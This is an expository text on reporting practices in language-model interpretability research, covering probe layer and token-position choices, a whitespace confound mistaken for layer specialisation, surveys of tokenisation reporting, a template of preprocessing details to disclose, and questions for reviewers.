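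Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer at about 44% of each model's depth and fixed their decision rules before the experiments. A sweep over ten depths supported the choice of layer, since the probes' AUC there, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. They also transferred probes and steering vectors between models. The steering vectors lost more of their effect than the probes in 11 of 12 pairs of models, but nine pairs were inconclusive under the fixed thresholds. Fixing the thresholds in advance reduced the temptation to report only the first count.

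The best token position for a probe may differ between models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses the end-of-turn token for Gemma 3 27B and the last prompt token for Qwen 3.5 122B, chosen by how well the probes did on held-out data. It also shows results by position and layer. Choosing separately for each model is fair if the researcher tries the same positions in both and computes the final scores on data not used to make the choice.

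Some problems can be detected before running a model. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) disturbed early or late layers and compared the loss of accuracy on solutions to maths problems and on encyclopedia articles. In all five models, disturbing the early layers seemed to harm maths more, relative to disturbing the late layers. This pattern could be mistaken for evidence that early layers specialise in maths.

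However, whitespace made up 8 to 10% of the tokens the models had to predict in the maths texts, compared with under 3% in the articles. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at most positions in the maths texts, and this was correct more often there than in the articles. When Li and colleagues excluded whitespace, the effect reversed in all three models they examined in detail, for example from +0.025 to −0.025 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Finding the original effect in five models did not rule out whitespace as the cause, because the imbalance in the texts was similar for each tokeniser.

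Li and colleagues then wrote a rule that uses only the tokenisers' output to predict which pairs of text collections carry this risk. Its predictions were right for every new pair they scored. They fixed the rule in advance but set the thresholds for judging it after seeing some results, so they describe this test as exploratory.

### What researchers report

Baeumel and colleagues, whose experiment separated input tokens from output tokens, also surveyed 120 papers on numeric reasoning. The papers appeared at four computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and had words such as "math" or "number" in their titles. They checked whether each paper mentions how the models' tokenisers split numbers.

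| Treatment of numeric tokenisation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 11 | 9% |
| Not stated, although the paper compares models that split numbers differently | 83 | 69% |
| Not stated, and all models are of one type | 20 | 17% |
| Not stated, and impossible to determine | 6 | 5% |

The survey covers only one kind of task, so these shares may not apply to probing studies. Baeumel and colleagues also acknowledge that selecting papers by title and labelling them by hand may have caused errors, and that they can't estimate how much tokenisation affected the papers' results.

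Readers can often check how a tokeniser splits "578", because many tokenisers are public, but they can't look up which end of a text a script cut off. Even Kirin found no record of how inputs to the probes in version 1 of the preference study had been truncated.

There is less evidence for interpretability. Noël examined five papers that switch off single autoencoder features. Only one states where it measured the effect, which was at a single hand-picked token, but Noël's conclusion counts all five as not reporting the position. The audit can't show what the researchers did but didn't report. Noël's earlier draft also left out the position, because it "did not look like a choice".

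Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for a different omission and found that none of the ten interpretability papers they had deliberately selected had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They report the same for another 30, but their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell what sections those papers had.

General checklists leave these details to the authors' judgement. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks whether a paper discloses all the information needed to reproduce its main results. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes its completed checklist, where the answer is given as yes because the paper describes its models, data and analyses. The question doesn't mention tokenisation, padding or truncation, so authors can honestly answer yes without considering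 them.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field has no standard way to audit experiments. They propose guidelines with minimal requirements, and warn that meeting them doesn't prove a study correct. As a precedent, they cite a biology standard that lists the minimum details to report for microarray experiments. Their sample guideline for probing is to follow it up with causal interventions, but these would not reveal that an input had been truncated.

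### A reporting template

A similar minimum for studies of hidden states fits in one table. The example entries continue the invented comparison of emails.

| Entry | Example | Error that a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tokeniser revision | Exact revision of each, and the library version | An update or mismatch that changes the tokens |
| Special tokens and template | One beginning-of-sequence token, no chat template | A missing or doubled token, or a template in only one group |
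| Padding side and mask | Left; mask and position numbers supplied; padding test passed | Hidden states that depend on the other texts in the batch |
| Precision and batch size | bfloat16, 16 emails per batch | Rounding differences that look like effects |
| Length limit and side cut | 256 tokens, end cut | Labels whose evidence the model never received |
| Truncation rate by group | Model A 15%, model B 40%, each also split by label | A gap that comes from unequal truncation |
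| Token position | Last token of the email in both models | A padding token, or tokens with different roles |
| Pooling | None, since each email has one state | Averages that depend on length or on an extreme first token |
| Exclusions | None | Different test items for each model, or a result that applies only to short texts |

An entry can be as short as the one sentence Balogh used to state how the code found the last real token. Some entries need more than one value. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), for example, lists version 4.57.6 of the Transformers library for generating text and version 5.9.0 for scoring it.

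Reporting the numerical precision helps readers interpret a failed reproduction. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) used bfloat16, and 3.0% of its best-layer choices changed when the researchers repeated the calculation. Someone who gets a different layer for a few inputs therefore needn't suspect a mistake.

The entry on special tokens can matter far more. For one published autoencoder, Noël found that including the first position lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, where 1 means perfect reconstruction.

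### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who has only the paper can't run the padding test, but can look for answers to these questions. Questions about problems that could undermine the whole claim come first.

1. Did the model receive the part of the text that determines the label? Compare the length limit and the side cut with the usual length of the texts.
2. Do the groups differ in length, truncation rate or tokens per word? If so, look for a baseline that uses only the token count.
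3. Which token or average represents each item, and does it have the same role in every model?
4. Could related items be in both the training and the test data?
5. Did the researchers test their padding or run the texts one at a time?
6. How many settings did they try, and when did they choose the one they report?
7. Is the difference they report larger than the changes between reasonable settings?

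If the paper leaves out an answer, the reviewer can sometimes work it out. Counting the tokens in a public dataset requires only the tokeniser and an ordinary computer. In the email example, this count would reveal the truncation rates of 15% and 40%. If the code is available, running it on a few inputs is better than only reading it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) compares evaluators that may run a study's code with evaluators that may only read it, to identify failures that reading alone misses.

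If a paper doesn't report how much its result depends on preprocessing, the reviewer should ask the authors. Until they answer, the result describes the model together with its preprocessing, and the reviewer can't tell how much of it comes from the hidden states.
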